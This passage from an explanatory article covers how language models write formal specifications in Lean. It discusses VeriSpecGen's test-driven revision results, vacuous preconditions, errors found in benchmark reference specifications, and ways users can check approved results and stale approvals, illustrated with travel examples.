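3. It writes the specification, and Lean tries to prove that each example gets the right verdict.
4. If an example fails, the LLM repairs the part of the specification that covers the requirement concerned.
5. Once everything passes, the LLM invents new examples designed to break the specification.

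One task is to find the most frequent element of a list. In [1,2] both numbers occur once, and the task's tie-breaking rule makes 2 a wrong answer. If the specification accepts 2, VeriSpecGen traces the failure to that rule and leaves the rest of the specification unchanged.

Ye and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions. The figures are the percentage of tasks for which the specification passed VERINA's own tests, which VeriSpecGen could not see:

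| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no revision | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Revision by the model's own judgement | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Revision using tests, without separate requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| Full method without the final attempts to break it | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| Full method | 86.6% | 50.3% |

For the weaker model, feedback was useful only if it identified the requirement that had failed. Without that information, revising the specification made it worse.

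VeriSpecGen's own tests took their expected outputs from a program written by an LLM. If that program implements the description incorrectly, the tests will push the specification towards the same error. VERINA's hidden tests can expose such errors, but a company using the method on a new task has none.

Passing finite tests doesn't guarantee a usable specification either. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, demonstrate this with a simple requirement: for any whole number *x*, return any larger whole number *y*. Besides a postcondition, each specification has a precondition, which says which inputs it covers. The researchers deliberately wrote good and bad versions and tested them on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with two right and two wrong outputs for each:

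| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| None | *y* ≥ *x* | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| None | *y* = *x* + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| *x* > 0 | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Never true | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

In the last row, the postcondition gets a perfect score, but the specification covers no inputs, so every program meets it. An evaluation that tests only the outputs would miss this. Nair and colleagues could not measure how often AI systems make this mistake.

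They also evaluated specifications that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for 350 tasks from VERINA and CLEVER, using four different set-ups. On VERINA, between 85% and 96% of the attempts produced a specification that passed Lean's type check, which shows that it is well formed but not that it has the intended meaning. The tests of meaning were much less informative. Of 756 attempts, 185 passed and 102 had no result. In 357 of the other 469, the evaluation software reported an error, and in the remaining 112 there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether the specification was wrong.

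In one of the failed evaluations, the task was to remove duplicates from a list and sort it. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification described the same list as the benchmark's reference specification, but in different terms. Lean could not evaluate the tests automatically, so the software recorded a score of zero.

### Who checked the reference specifications?

CLEVER scores a specification by whether it agrees with a hidden reference, so an error in the reference can penalise a correct specification. Nair and colleagues confirmed that all 350 references compile. They also compared the wording of the original references with the exported copies, and used an LLM to look for mismatches with the task descriptions. But they didn't determine which of the discrepancies were real errors, so they give no error rate for the references.

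They did find one clear error, in a task to calculate the area of a triangle from a side *a* and a height *h*. The reference requires this:

*if a = 0, then the result is 0 and (if a ≠ 0, then 2 × result / a = h)*

The reference specification puts the formula for ordinary triangles inside the condition *a* = 0, where it can never apply. For a side of 2 and a height of 3, a program could return 999 and still meet that specification. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification correctly required 3.

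Another reference, for adding *x* and *y*, looks harmless. Nair and colleagues read it as equivalent to the model's specification, which says that the program must return *x* + *y*. As printed in their paper, however, the reference requires only this:

*there is a number r such that, if the program returns r, then r − x − y = 0*

Setting *r* = *x* + *y* makes *r* − *x* − *y* equal 0 whatever the program returns, so every program meets the reference specification. To require a correct sum, the specification would need "the program returns r, and" in place of "if the program returns r, then". An automated search failed to prove the two specifications equivalent. The researchers treated this as inconclusive because a failed search doesn't show that no proof exists, but in this case no proof could exist.

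Both references are only a few lines long, and people who knew Lean wrote or examined them. Testing them with a wrong output such as 999 would have exposed both errors, so mutation is worth using even on specifications that look too simple to get wrong.

### Needs that nobody noticed, and facts that change

Suppose the traveller has approved a specification that doesn't mention stairs because she hasn't thought about them. Mutation won't reveal the omission if none of her examples involves a floor number. Back-translation won't reveal it either, because even an accurate translation contains only the conditions she approved.

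Questions about where candidate solutions differ are more likely to uncover a requirement the user forgot to state. If one itinerary books a room on the ground floor and another books one on the third, a tool could ask which she prefers, and the question would remind her. But two itineraries can differ in hundreds of details, such as the colour of the curtains. Lahiri says that tools need to rank specifications by how many bugs they are likely to prevent, so that users see the important ones first. For a trip, the tool would have to rank the floor above the curtains, perhaps by using previous travellers' complaints.

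Users can also check accepted results instead of the specification. If a travel company shows customers 30 accepted itineraries chosen at random, and they would gladly take all 30, it can be fairly confident that fewer than one in ten are unwanted. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no unwanted itinerary among 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. To get the same confidence for a rate of 1%, the company would need about 300 itineraries. They have to come from the system that customers will use, since a better optimiser may find different gaps in the specification. Some problems appear only during the trip, so the company should ask customers again when they return.

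Approval can also go out of date. Lahiri notes that most software development is changing existing code, where the intent includes both what should change and what should stay the same. Old tests protect what should stay the same, but they can also preserve a decision that no longer applies. Suppose a shop owner approves a test in which a customer gets a refund after 20 days, and later shortens the refund period to 14. A correct new program will fail the old test, which is annoying, but somebody will at least notice the failure.

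A change is more dangerous when it makes no test fail, as when an airline drops a flight that is still in last month's timetable. The remedy is to record which facts the approval relied on and check them again when they matter, such as just before payment. This works for timetables and prices because a program can look them up. But if a traveller who was happy with a third-floor room breaks her ankle a week before the trip, no database will show that her needs have changed. The travel company could send her the plan again before she leaves and ask whether it still suits her.
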